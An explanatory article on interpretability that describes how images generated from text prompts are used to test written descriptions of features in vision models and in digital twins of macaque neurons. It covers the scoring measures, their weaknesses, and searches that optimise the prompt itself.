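# Using text prompts to generate images that activate a model's internal features: methods, losses and alternatives

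## Features, activations and text-to-image diffusion models

Neural networks that process images turn each picture into many thousands of internal numbers before they produce an output such as a class label. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the individual numbers respond to. For a long time they used existing photographs or images optimised pixel by pixel. Text-to-image diffusion models, which produce a picture from a written prompt, added another method. A researcher describes in words what a number seems to respond to, generates pictures from the description, runs them through the network and records how high the number is. The description only approximates what the network computes.

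### Features and their activations

Here, a feature is a single measurable quantity inside a model, and researchers want to find out what it means. Its activation is its value for a given input, written a(x) for an image x. The simplest example is a single neuron. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) defines a neuron's activation as the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, while other work measures it after the nonlinear function that follows. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each neuron has a copy at each position. Researchers often treat the whole grid of copies, called a channel, as one feature and sum or average the activations over the positions.

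*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) examines unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. A first image optimised to activate this unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the researchers optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs roughly supported this interpretation, and one with a high a(x) showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. A researcher who settled on "dog's head" after seeing the first image and tested that phrase only on pictures of dogs would have measured high activations and kept the wrong description.

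The raw value of a(x) has no natural scale. One way to judge whether a value is high is to compute its natural-image percentile, the percentage of a set of real images that activate the feature less than the given image does. *Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a study of neurons in macaque visual cortex, uses the 95th percentile as the threshold for a strong response.

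Some neurons resist any single description. Unit 55 in a later layer of GoogLeNet responds to the faces of cats and of foxes, and also to car bodies. Such a feature is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around the problem. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version. If the vector h holds the activations of one layer for one image, the SAE computes

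u = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = W′ u + b′

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and u has many more entries than h (8 to 32 times as many in their experiments). Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖u‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h. The second penalises the total size of the entries of u, which drives most of them to zero. Each entry of u is then treated as a feature with its own a(x).

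Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image encoder (a network that outputs a numerical summary of a picture rather than a label), and found units for whales and for sharks and rays. They also counted how many features matched a whole heading of WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings that contains the ImageNet classes. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE units (only about one in a thousand) passed their strictest threshold, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the encoder's 61,440 original neurons. But the measure is narrow, because a unit for fur texture would fail it even if a short phrase described the unit exactly.

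### Activation maximization and why it needed a prior

An obvious first step in studying a feature is to look at the photographs that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear how many photographs to keep or how to find what they have in common, and that only part of each one may be responsible for the activation. They proposed activation maximization, which instead searches all possible images of a fixed overall brightness ‖x‖ = ρ for the x that maximises a(x). The search starts from random pixels. Backpropagation gives the gradient of a(x), that is, how a small change in each pixel would change the activation. Each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, then returns the image to the fixed norm. The steps repeat until the activation stops rising. On small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches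 of natural scenes, nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern. This surprised the researchers, because such a function is not guaranteed to have a single peak.

On larger networks, the same procedure produces noise. *Feature Visualization* shows images full of meaningless, high-frequency patterns that nonetheless activate the network strongly. It attributes part of the problem to layers that shrink the grid of positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and says that the rest is not fully understood. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) explains more generally that the set of all possible images is so vast that it contains many that strongly activate a neuron but resemble nothing it responds to in real pictures.

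Researchers tried to keep the search near natural images with hand-made rules. Blurring the image at each step, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, removes noise but also weakens real edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step favours patterns that survive such changes. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that these rules fail on large modern classifiers, however many transformations one applies. They optimised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, and the results had much more high-frequency energy than real photographs. Their method fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes fall.

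Nguyen and colleagues had taken another route and replaced the rules with a trained network. They used a generator G that turns a code y (a vector of 4,096 numbers in their preferred version) into a realistic picture, and searched for the code that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient runs from the neuron back through the image to the code, and both networks stay fixed. The search can therefore reach only images that G can generate. G supplies a generative prior, a learned tendency to produce some images rather than others, whatever the feature. Results looked far more like photographs than before, but faces came out badly, and quality fell as the classifier's architecture differed more from the one used to train G. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes a successor that used a second trained network to keep the codes realistic and added a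 little random noise at each update for variety.

Fel and colleagues object that such a prior makes it impossible to separate the target model's contribution from the generator's. Nguyen and colleagues mention in passing that they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognisable the image was. They chose their settings by how the images looked. A recognisable image is therefore not evidence of high activation, which has to be measured separately.

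### How a latent diffusion model turns words into a picture

Diffusion models offer a much broader prior than those early generators, and many accept a written description. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. The design has three trained parts.

The first is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. If the compression factor is 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. Diffusion runs on this grid, which takes much less computation than running it on pixels.

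The second part is a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a text embedding C. This embedding is a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

The third part is the denoising network. To train it, developers take the latent z of a captioned picture, pick a step t at random, and mix in random noise ε:

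zₜ = √αₜ · z + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first steps to nearly 0 at the last, where almost only noise remains. The network receives zₜ, t and C and outputs ε̂, an estimate of the noise ε. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².

The text embedding enters the network through cross-attention. At each position of the grid, the network computes a query vector from the current state of the picture. From each vector of the text embedding it computes a key and a value. The formula is

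softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query. Comparing a position's query with all the keys gives a set of weights that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. Different words can in this way act on different parts of the picture. Rombach and colleagues built the denoising network as a U-Net, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions; some later generators put a transformer in its place.

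Generation runs the noising process backwards. It starts from a latent z_T of pure noise. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, write out one step of DDIM, a common sampling method, which one can split into two lines:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁) · ε̂

The first line removes all the estimated noise at once to give a guess at the finished latent. The second puts back slightly less noise than before. After tens of these steps, the decoder turns the last latent into a picture. DDIM adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the picture depends only on that noise, the text embedding and the settings. The computer generates the starting noise from a number called the random seed, so using the same seed, prompt and settings reproduces a picture exactly. Changing only the seed gives a different picture that fits the same prompt.

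In practice the prompt has too little effect when the network simply receives it, and generators strengthen it by classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to work with and without a prompt, by replacing the prompt with an empty token ∅ in a random fraction of the training examples. At each sampling step the network runs twice, and the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

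ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(zₜ, C) − w · ε̂(zₜ, ∅)

With w = 0, this is ordinary conditioning on the prompt. A larger w pushes the latent further in the direction the prompt changes the estimate, and away from what the network would have generated without a prompt. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) and *Generative Models* (2026) instead use a weight equal to 1 + w, so 0 ignores the prompt and 1 is ordinary conditioning. Because w = 7 corresponds to a weight of 8 in their notation, it helps to check which notation each experiment uses before comparing them.

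The formula has a probabilistic reading. By Bayes' rule, the probability p(C|z) that a picture z goes with prompt C is proportional to p(z|C)/p(z), and the difference between the two noise estimates approximates the gradient of its logarithm, up to a factor. Guided sampling therefore aims roughly at pictures with a high value of

p(z|C) · p(C|z)ʷ

that is, pictures which are likely under the prompt and from which one could also guess the prompt. Ho and Salimans stress that this holds only loosely, because the outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any probability. The effect is clear all the same: samples look better and differ less from one another. In their illustration with three overlapping clusters of points, stronger guidance moves each cluster away from the other two and squeezes it into a smaller region. A researcher who measures a feature on strongly guided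 pictures is thus testing it mostly on the most typical renderings of the prompt, and may miss a response to less typical ones.

### The chain from feature to activation

Put together, the method passes through six stages:

feature → description → prompt → text embedding → image → activation

Lad and colleagues carried out the whole sequence for 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate one. For each area they had a digital twin, a neural network trained on recordings from monkeys to predict how strongly each neuron fires in response to a picture. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and took the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted response for each neuron. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, had already captioned the photographs in detail. Using only the captions, it wrote a short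 hypothesis about what drives or suppresses the neuron, then turned the hypothesis into prompts from which Imagen 4.0 generated pictures. The researchers shifted, scaled and rotated each picture to suit the neuron, because otherwise a correct description would fail whenever the right shape was in the wrong place. The twin then predicted the neuron's response to the adjusted pictures.

The links of the chain differ in kind.

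| Link | What carries it | Computed or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature to description | A person or a language model summarises what the most activating images share | Guessed |
| Description to prompt | A person or a language model chooses the wording, the scene and the style | Guessed |
| Prompt to text embedding | The text encoder | Computed; the same prompt always gives the same embedding |
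| Text embedding to image | The generator, with a seed and a guidance weight | Computed, but the generative prior and the seed fill in whatever the prompt leaves open |
| Image to activation | The target model | Computed |

A computed link can still lose or add information. The text encoder may give nearly the same vectors to two prompts that differ in ways that matter to the feature, and the generator always adds details the prompt doesn't mention, such as a background, a light source or a camera angle. In the study by Lad and colleagues, even the final link is exact only for the twin, and how the monkey's neuron would respond has to be inferred from the twin's accuracy.

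The mixture makes failures hard to interpret. If the activation a(x) is low, the description may be wrong, the prompt may express it badly, or the generator may be unable to draw it, and the value alone doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't indicate how to correct the words, in the way a gradient indicates how to correct a pixel. Augustin and colleagues make the related complaint that writing a prompt to maximise a neuron's activation requires already knowing what the neuron responds to.

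### Features outside and inside the generator

So far, the feature has belonged to a separate target model: a classifier, an image encoder or a model of a brain area. The generator and target model share only the image, so the target model never receives the prompt. Because the target model accepts any image, a researcher can compare the feature's activation for a generated image with its activations for a million photographs on the same scale.

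Features can also belong to the generator itself. The denoising network runs many times to produce one image, so a feature has a value at every step and at every position of the grid. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) recorded one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps and treated the six values at each position as a single trajectory. The text embedding influences the image through cross-attention layers, so a feature there may respond directly to the words before anything recognisable has formed. In that case, a high activation is weaker evidence of how the finished image looks. However, researchers can add the feature's direction to the generator's internal activations, which they call steering, and see how the output changes.

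A form of this second case dates from the same time as activation maximization. Erhan and colleagues also worked with deep belief networks, which can generate images. They fixed one internal unit at 1 while the rest of the network produced samples, and the samples looked like whole training examples. Activation maximization on the same units produced results more like fragments of images. The researchers suspected that the fragments represented the unit more accurately, because the other units had also shaped the samples.

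The same doubt applies to pictures made from prompts. If a picture from the prompt "a lawn mower" strongly activates a feature, the activation may come from grass. The picture will probably contain grass, since most photographs of lawn mowers show them on it. Nguyen and colleagues used this example to argue for optimised images: if grass appears in an image optimised for the lawn-mower neuron, one can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. This argument doesn't apply to a prompted picture, because the activation played no part in generating it. A word can also be correct but too broad to distinguish one feature from another, as "water" would be for four neurons that Augustin and colleagues found in one classifier. Each neuron responded to a different kind of water, and none responded strongly to the images optimised for the other three.

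A high a(x) on an image generated from a text description shows that the image activates the feature. The description could still be wrong, because the image may only contain something that overlaps with what the feature responds to. Whether the researcher can rule this out depends on which other images they generated and measured.

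## Testing a written description of a feature by generating images from it

A written description of a feature implies a prediction. New images that fit the description should activate the feature strongly, and unrelated images should not. Text-to-image generators let researchers check this prediction for almost any description, even if nobody has collected suitable photographs. The full test has seven steps:

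1. Run a large set of real images through the target model and keep those that activate the feature most and those that activate it least.
2. Write a caption for each of these images.
3. Condense the captions into one description.
4. Write several prompts that fit the description.
5. Generate images from the prompts.
6. Run the generated images through the target model and record a(x) for each one.
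7. Compare the results with the activations for control images, which have no connection to the description.

Choices such as how many images to try for each neuron can change the success rate considerably, as in the macaque study by Lad and colleagues.

### The test on macaque neurons

Lad and colleagues kept a neuron only if the digital twin's predictions for new images had a correlation above 0.4 with the neuron's average recorded response. In V1, 84% of the recorded neurons met this condition, but in V4 only 52% did, so the V4 results leave out nearly half the neurons. The 15 least activating photographs are informative only if a neuron has some baseline activity that an image can reduce, so the researchers looked for suppressive features in only 166 of the 205 neurons in V4 and 343 of the 438 in V1.

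Lad and colleagues compared captions of the photographs instead of having Gemini compare the photographs directly, because such models are poor at comparing many images at once and tend to identify objects rather than shapes or orientations. They are much better at finding what several texts have in common. Each caption was a long paragraph describing exact shades, textures, positions and proportions in enough detail for someone to recreate the picture. To check the captions, the researchers generated new images from them and compared these with the originals using the image encoder DINOv3. The new images resembled their originals much more than they resembled random photographs, although fine details differed.

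Gemini then condensed the 15 captions into one paragraph. Lad and colleagues instructed it to use concrete visual terms, such as "a thin curved metallic edge" rather than "a tool", to list the properties that could change without affecting the neuron, and to give the feature's usual colour, size and position. Gemini wrote each description once and didn't revise it based on the neuron's responses. Lad and colleagues had refined the instructions on a small set of other V4 neurons, but they did not test how much the results depend on the wording.

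For each description, Gemini wrote 15 prompts that kept the essential features and varied the rest, and Imagen generated one image from each prompt. The researchers then tried rotating each image through the full circle, shifting it by up to 1.5% of its width or height, and resizing it by up to 10%. They kept the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest when testing a suppressive description. They scored each neuron by its best image, so a neuron counts as a success if even one of its 15 images passes the threshold after these adjustments.

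The table shows the percentage of neurons that passed. For the control, Lad and colleagues put randomly chosen photographs through the same alignment search.

| Neurons | Threshold (natural-image percentile) | Images from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activation | Above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | Below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
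| V4, suppression | Below 1st | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activation | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activation | Above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppression | Below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppression | Below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Lad and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to the content of the descriptions, but the comparison is probably unfair. They don't state how many random photographs they used per neuron, or whether they took the best of them. By definition, 5% of the screened photographs lie above the 95th percentile, so the best of 15 drawn at random would pass for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without alignment. The control figure is only 8.8%, so the random photographs can't have been scored by the best of 15, as the generated images were.

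A success rate of 96.1% is still good compared with 54%, but much less striking. The stricter threshold, the 99th percentile, is more informative. The best of 15 random photographs would exceed it for only about 14% of neurons, whereas the generated images did so for 84.4% of V4 neurons and 80.6% of V1 neurons. The descriptions therefore clearly contain information about what activates these neurons.

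Suppression in V1 looks weaker on this comparison than in the original one. 56.6% of neurons fell below the 5th percentile, which is about what 15 random photographs would achieve by chance. The descriptions have a clear advantage only at the 1st percentile, where the figure was 47.8%, against 14% by chance. Lad and colleagues offer several explanations but can't decide between them. One description may not cover the many ways an image can fail to suit a V1 neuron. Language, or the models that process it, may also be too coarse to capture properties such as the exact angle of an edge or the spacing of stripes.

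### What the alignment adds, and what the twin leaves open

Many of the generated images produced extreme responses before alignment, and the alignment search increased the responses further. Lad and colleagues plot this gain without giving a number, and report that it was smaller in V1 than in V4.

The rotation is the important part of the search, since the shifts and changes in size are small. V1 neurons are sharply tuned to orientation, and Imagen has no way to draw an edge at the angle a given neuron prefers. The search finds that angle by trying them all, so a V1 neuron can pass even if its description gives the wrong orientation or none. The 96.1% success rate in V1 is therefore evidence that the descriptions name the right kind of pattern, but not that they specify the angle, which is one of the main things a neuroscientist would want to know about a V1 neuron.

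The thresholds are also lenient compared with the photographs used to write the descriptions. Gemini worked from the 15 photographs that activated each neuron most, while about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above the 95th percentile and 12,000 above the 99th. A generated image can therefore pass and still activate the neuron much less than the top 15 do. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare responses to the generated images with responses to each neuron's top 15, and they call this a natural next step.

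No monkey saw the generated images, so all the responses are the twin's predictions. The researchers cite earlier work in which recordings confirmed the predictions of similar twins, but they consider a direct experiment essential.

The parts of the pipeline also rely on similar data, which can inflate the success rate. The screened photographs come from ImageNet, the V4 twin uses a network trained on ImageNet, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with it. Features that are common in ImageNet therefore tend to be easy to caption, draw and model. Random photographs pass through the same twin and benefit from the same bias, so the bias can't account for the whole result. Lad and colleagues conclude that their figures hold for images like those in ImageNet and may not extend to others, such as scientific images or artworks.

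### Using generated images to choose or revise a description

The macaque study used generated images only to test a finished description. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) uses them to choose among several candidate descriptions. Its method, Describe-and-Dissect, starts with the real images that activate a neuron most, together with crops of the regions where the neuron is most active. A captioning model, BLIP, describes each image. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what most of the captions share and produces five candidate descriptions. Stable Diffusion generates 10 images for each candidate, and the method ranks all 50 images by how strongly they activate the neuron.

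To compare the candidates, Bai and colleagues take the five highest-ranked images of each one, square their ranks and average the squares. The candidate with the lowest average comes first. A candidate in place p then receives the score

(5 − p) · s

where s is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between its generated images and the neuron's most activating real images. The factor s favours candidates whose images also look like the real ones. The candidate with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

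Bai and colleagues argue that generating new images helps separate what a neuron detects from things that merely occur alongside it in the original data. The measured benefit was small. On 200 neurons from a ResNet-50 classifier, the average human rating on a five-point scale was 3.84 when the first candidate label was used and 3.97 when generated images were used to choose among the candidates. For one neuron, the label changed from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings", which is specific enough to test. The choice made no difference in the earliest of the four layers, possibly because the candidates there were too similar. Three versions of the scoring rule received average ratings between 3.91 and 3.95, so the exact rule hardly mattered.

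This ranking only compares the candidates with each other, so one of the five ranks first even if all of them are wrong. The score doesn't show whether images generated from that description activate the neuron any more than a random photograph would. They need a separate comparison with control images before the description can count as tested.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent that revises its prompts after each result. MAIA consists of GPT-4V (a language model that accepts images) and a set of tools that GPT-4V operates by writing short Python programs. It often begins by requesting the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most. It then forms a hypothesis, writes prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and receives the neuron's activation for each generated image, along with a mask that marks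 the most active regions. For example, MAIA can test whether a neuron responds to bow ties in general by generating an image of one on a pet and another on a child. It relies on the language model's judgement to revise prompts, unlike methods that search for a prompt by following the gradient of the activation.

MAIA can also edit an existing image with a written instruction, such as adding antelope horns to a horse. The edited image should differ from the original mainly in the horns, whereas two separately generated images would usually also differ in lighting, background and pose. If the activation rises after the edit, the horns are a much more likely cause than the background, provided that the editing model did not change the background too.

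Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. They compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, a captioning model trained on human descriptions of neurons, and, for a quarter of the neurons, with those from human experts using MAIA's tools. A fresh copy of GPT-4 used each description to write prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones. For the description "intricate masks", the first group included a Venetian mask and the second included a red bus. Three descriptions per neuron gave a pool of 42 prompts. Another copy of GPT-4 then selected the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least.

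MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three models and often did as well as the experts'. The researchers found the same pattern on artificial neurons they had built from an object detector, for which they knew the correct answer. They point out, however, that the test mainly compares labelling methods with one another and works only if the descriptions lead to relevant prompts. If all three descriptions miss what a neuron responds to, the pool of 42 prompts will probably miss it too. The neutral prompts are also easy to tell apart from the others, so a neuron that responds to any face, masked or not, would probably separate a Venetian mask from a red bus just as well as a neuron for masks.

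Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA, an agent that designs its own experiments, still needed human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. As a partial remedy, they let it prompt a second copy of GPT-4V, which had no access to the earlier experiments, to describe what a group of images had in common. They also tested the final description on new images, which helps because an agent that has tried many prompts may give too much weight to the ones that happened to work.

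Later projects have kept MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for a newer language model and gives the agent more freedom in writing its experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label the units of sparse autoencoders. It instructs the agent to prefer one to three prompts or edits at a time and limits it to 25 rounds. Such small experiments take little compute, but a single odd image can strongly influence the next hypothesis.

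### Scores for generated images

Several scores summarise how strongly the generated images activate a feature, and they can disagree. The natural-image percentile saturates at 100, so it can't distinguish an image that barely exceeds the best photograph from one that activates the feature ten times as strongly.

The ratio to the best real image avoids this problem. It is

a(x) / a(x*)

where x is the generated image and x* is the real image with the highest activation. A ratio of 1 means that the generated image does as well as the best photograph. The ratio makes sense only if an activation of zero means no response and negative values don't occur. If only a few photographs activate a feature strongly, an image at the 99th percentile may have a low ratio, which is the possibility that Lad and colleagues leave open.

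Both scores apply to single images, so a researcher has to decide whether to report the best image, the average or the whole set. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, instead compare all the generated images for a description with a set of control photographs. They use two measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the feature more than a randomly chosen control image. A value of 1 means that every generated image beats every control, and 0.5 means that the two groups can't be told apart. The mean activation difference (MAD) is

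(mean of generated activations − mean of control activations) / s₀

where s₀ is the standard deviation of the control activations.

Suppose that five generated images have activations of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and five control images have activations of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5. Pairing each generated image with each control gives 25 pairs. The generated images, in order, have higher activations than 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 of the controls, which makes 21 wins. The generated images with activations 3 and 5 also tie with one control each. If each tie counts as half a win, as is usual, the AUC is 22/25 = 0.88. The formula that Kopf and colleagues print counts only wins and gives 0.84. Exact ties are rare for most features, but they can be common for features that pass through a ReLU, because many images then have an activation of exactly zero.

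The generated images have a mean activation of 5 and the controls a mean of 2.6, so the plain difference is 2.4. The controls have a standard deviation of about 1.52, so the MAD is 2.4/1.52, or about 1.58. If the highest generated activation were 70 instead of 7, the AUC would remain 0.88, but the plain difference would rise from 2.4 to 15. The AUC measures how consistently the generated images activate the feature more strongly than the controls. The MAD measures how much more strongly, but it is sensitive to a single extreme image.

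In the same example, the AUC of 0.88 does not show how much the generated images vary or how close they come to the feature's highest activations. The best generated image, at 7, exceeds all five controls, while the weakest, at 3, exceeds only three. If the best photograph in a much larger collection had an activation of 10, the ratio would be 0.7 for the best generated image and only 0.5 for the average one, but the AUC would still be 0.88.

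Kopf and colleagues checked their measures on the output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct description is the name of the class. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct name and between 0.44 and 0.49 with randomly chosen names. The MAD ranged from 6.46 to 13.12 for correct names and was close to zero for random ones. The measures can therefore distinguish a correct description from an unrelated one, but this test doesn't show whether they can distinguish it from a nearly correct one, which is usually the harder question for neurons inside the network.

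The generator and the prompt template also affect the scores. Generated images of a class activated its output neuron slightly more than real photographs did, although the two distributions overlapped strongly. For ImageNet classes, Stable Diffusion XL produced the most realistic results with "realistic photo of a close up of" before the class name. For a dataset of scenes, "photo of" worked better, and "a painting of" was the worst for both. Scores are therefore comparable only if the generator, template and control images are the same.

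The benchmark that Kopf and colleagues built on these measures also illustrates how the choice of measure can change a ranking. They compared three ways of describing 50 neurons near the end of a ResNet-50:

| Method | How it finds a description | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT | Picks the dataset label that best separates high from low activations | 0.96 | 4.62 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches the neuron to a list of words with the help of CLIP | 0.95 | 4.98 |
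| MILAN | Generates a caption for the most activating image regions | 0.44 | −0.08 |

INVERT has the highest AUC, but it selects its labels by AUC, which gives it an advantage. CLIP-Dissect scores highest on MAD. MILAN does no better than chance. Its descriptions include phrases such as "white areas" and "nothing", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues consider this a likely reason for its low scores, though they add that a good explanation should be understandable in itself. The same difficulty may contribute to the lower scores they found for neurons in early layers, which respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words.

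*LINE* (2026), in which a language model improves a neuron's description over several rounds, uses CoSy as a benchmark. LINE also generates images from its candidate descriptions. Any method that does this may have an advantage when it is tested on generated images, because it may settle on words that happen to suit the generator.

### Why a high score is not enough

All these scores measure whether images that fit the description activate the feature, so they can't show whether images that don't fit it also activate the feature. For the polysemantic GoogLeNet unit, the description "cat faces" would produce images with high activations and an excellent AUC, yet it omits the foxes and the car bodies. A description can also be too narrow for a feature with only one meaning. If a neuron responds to spots of any kind, "Dalmatians" will score very well because Dalmatians have spots.

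One V4 neuron in the macaque study responds to eye-like shapes. The description identified these shapes correctly, and the generated images had the right round, glossy forms. The neuron also responds to such shapes on many background colours, but the images didn't show this variety. They could still activate the neuron strongly, because they fell within the range it responds to.

To find what a description omits, one has to start from the activations instead. The traditional way is to ask people whether the description fits the real images that activate the neuron most. As Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description covers. It doesn't show whether every image that fits the description activates the neuron, which generated images can test.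 It also ignores moderate activations. Ratings of this kind are the main evidence for Describe-and-Dissect, whose labels averaged 4.15 out of 5 on ResNet-50, against 3.67 for the next best method. The raters saw only each neuron's ten most activating images.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose scoring a description by the correlation, over a whole set of real images, between a(x) and the presence of the described concept. The correlation falls if the description omits something that activates the neuron, because some strongly activating images then don't contain the concept. It also falls if the description is too broad, because many images then contain the concept without activating the neuron. Somebody has to decide for every image whether the concept is present, which Oikarinen and colleagues estimate would cost about $600 for a single description of a single neuron, with three raters per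 image. They reduced the cost by a factor of about 150, mainly by showing raters the images most likely to affect the result. In their comparison, the best descriptions came from a method that represents a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat. It did better than recent methods based on language models, including Describe-and-Dissect.

A description that is too broad can also score highly on generated images. If a feature responds only to golden retrievers and a researcher describes it as "dogs", many of the generated dogs may well be golden retrievers, because generators tend to produce typical examples. If six in ten are, and the other dogs activate the feature no more than the control images do, the AUC is still 0.8 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). Scoring by the best image makes passing even easier, because one golden retriever is enough. If only one dog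 in ten is a golden retriever, a set of 15 images will include at least one 79% of the time.

Lad and colleagues also tested how well the descriptions preserve the differences between neurons. For every pair of neurons, they measured how similarly the population responded to the photographs that most activated each neuron, then repeated this with the images generated from the two descriptions. If the descriptions captured what distinguishes each neuron, the two sets of similarities should agree. Their correlation was 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1. Both values are far above chance, but the V1 figure is about half the V4 figure, even though the same share of neurons (96.1%) had passed the 95th percentile in both areas. Many V1 descriptions were therefore good enough to activate their neuron but preserved much less of what distinguishes it from other neurons.

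How well a test detects an overly broad description depends on the control images. Random photographs rule out only descriptions unrelated to the feature. For the golden retriever feature, a more demanding test would generate other breeds, golden-haired animals that aren't dogs, and the parks and lawns where generators often place dogs. If other breeds don't activate the feature, "dogs" is too broad. If an empty lawn activates it, the description is wrong. The researcher can repeat this with progressively narrower phrases until there are none left to try, although some neurons respond to something more specific than any word describes.

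## Searching for the prompt automatically

In the methods described so far, a person or a language model writes the prompts, and researchers use the activation only to check whether they worked. Researchers can also use the activation to find the prompt. The text encoder, the generator and the target model are all differentiable, so the gradient of a(x) can be passed back from the feature through the image to the text. However, a gradient shows how to change numbers slightly, and words can't be changed this way because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "dog" and "wolf". A soft prompt avoids this problem by replacing words with vectors that can be adjusted freely. A hard prompt consists of real words, so the search needs a way to pass the gradient through the choice of each word.

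### Soft prompts

A text encoder first replaces each token of the prompt (a word or part of a word) with a vector from a fixed table. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, skip the table and optimise the vector itself. In their simplest version, the prompt t is a single free vector between the markers for the start and end of the text. For an internal feature, they search for

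t* = argmax over t of E_z [ a(G(z, τ(t))) ]

where τ is the text encoder, z is the starting noise, G is the whole generator including its decoder, and E_z is the average over starting noise. For a class output, they minimise −log p instead, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class. The objective contains no penalty for unrealistic images, because the generative prior is supposed to keep them realistic.

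If C = τ(t) is the text embedding and x is the finished image, the gradient is a product of three factors:

∂a/∂t = ∂a/∂x · ∂x/∂C · ∂C/∂t

The first factor comes from the target model, the second from the decoder and every denoising step, and the third from the text encoder. All these networks stay fixed, and only t changes. The second factor takes a lot of computation because ordinary sampling runs the denoising network many times and the gradient has to pass back through every run. Pennisi and colleagues therefore use a latent consistency model, a faster generator that needs fewer than ten steps.

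They also draw new starting noise for each update. If the noise stayed the same, the vector would adapt to it and lose its ability to produce varied images from other seeds. The search therefore produces a distribution of images, which a researcher can sample as often as necessary. Putting fixed words such as "A texture of" or "A shape of" in front of the free vector can narrow the search to the textures or shapes that most increase the output.

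On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the search for "bee" produced images of flowers, and the search for "dog sled" produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled. The older generator of Nguyen and colleagues produced bees for "bee". Pennisi and colleagues argue that this generator can only reproduce the kind of images it was trained on and may therefore hide what the classifier relies on. The flowers suggest that an image without a bee can raise the "bee" output, but they don't show that flowers raise it more than bees do. The researchers also compared the images only by eye.

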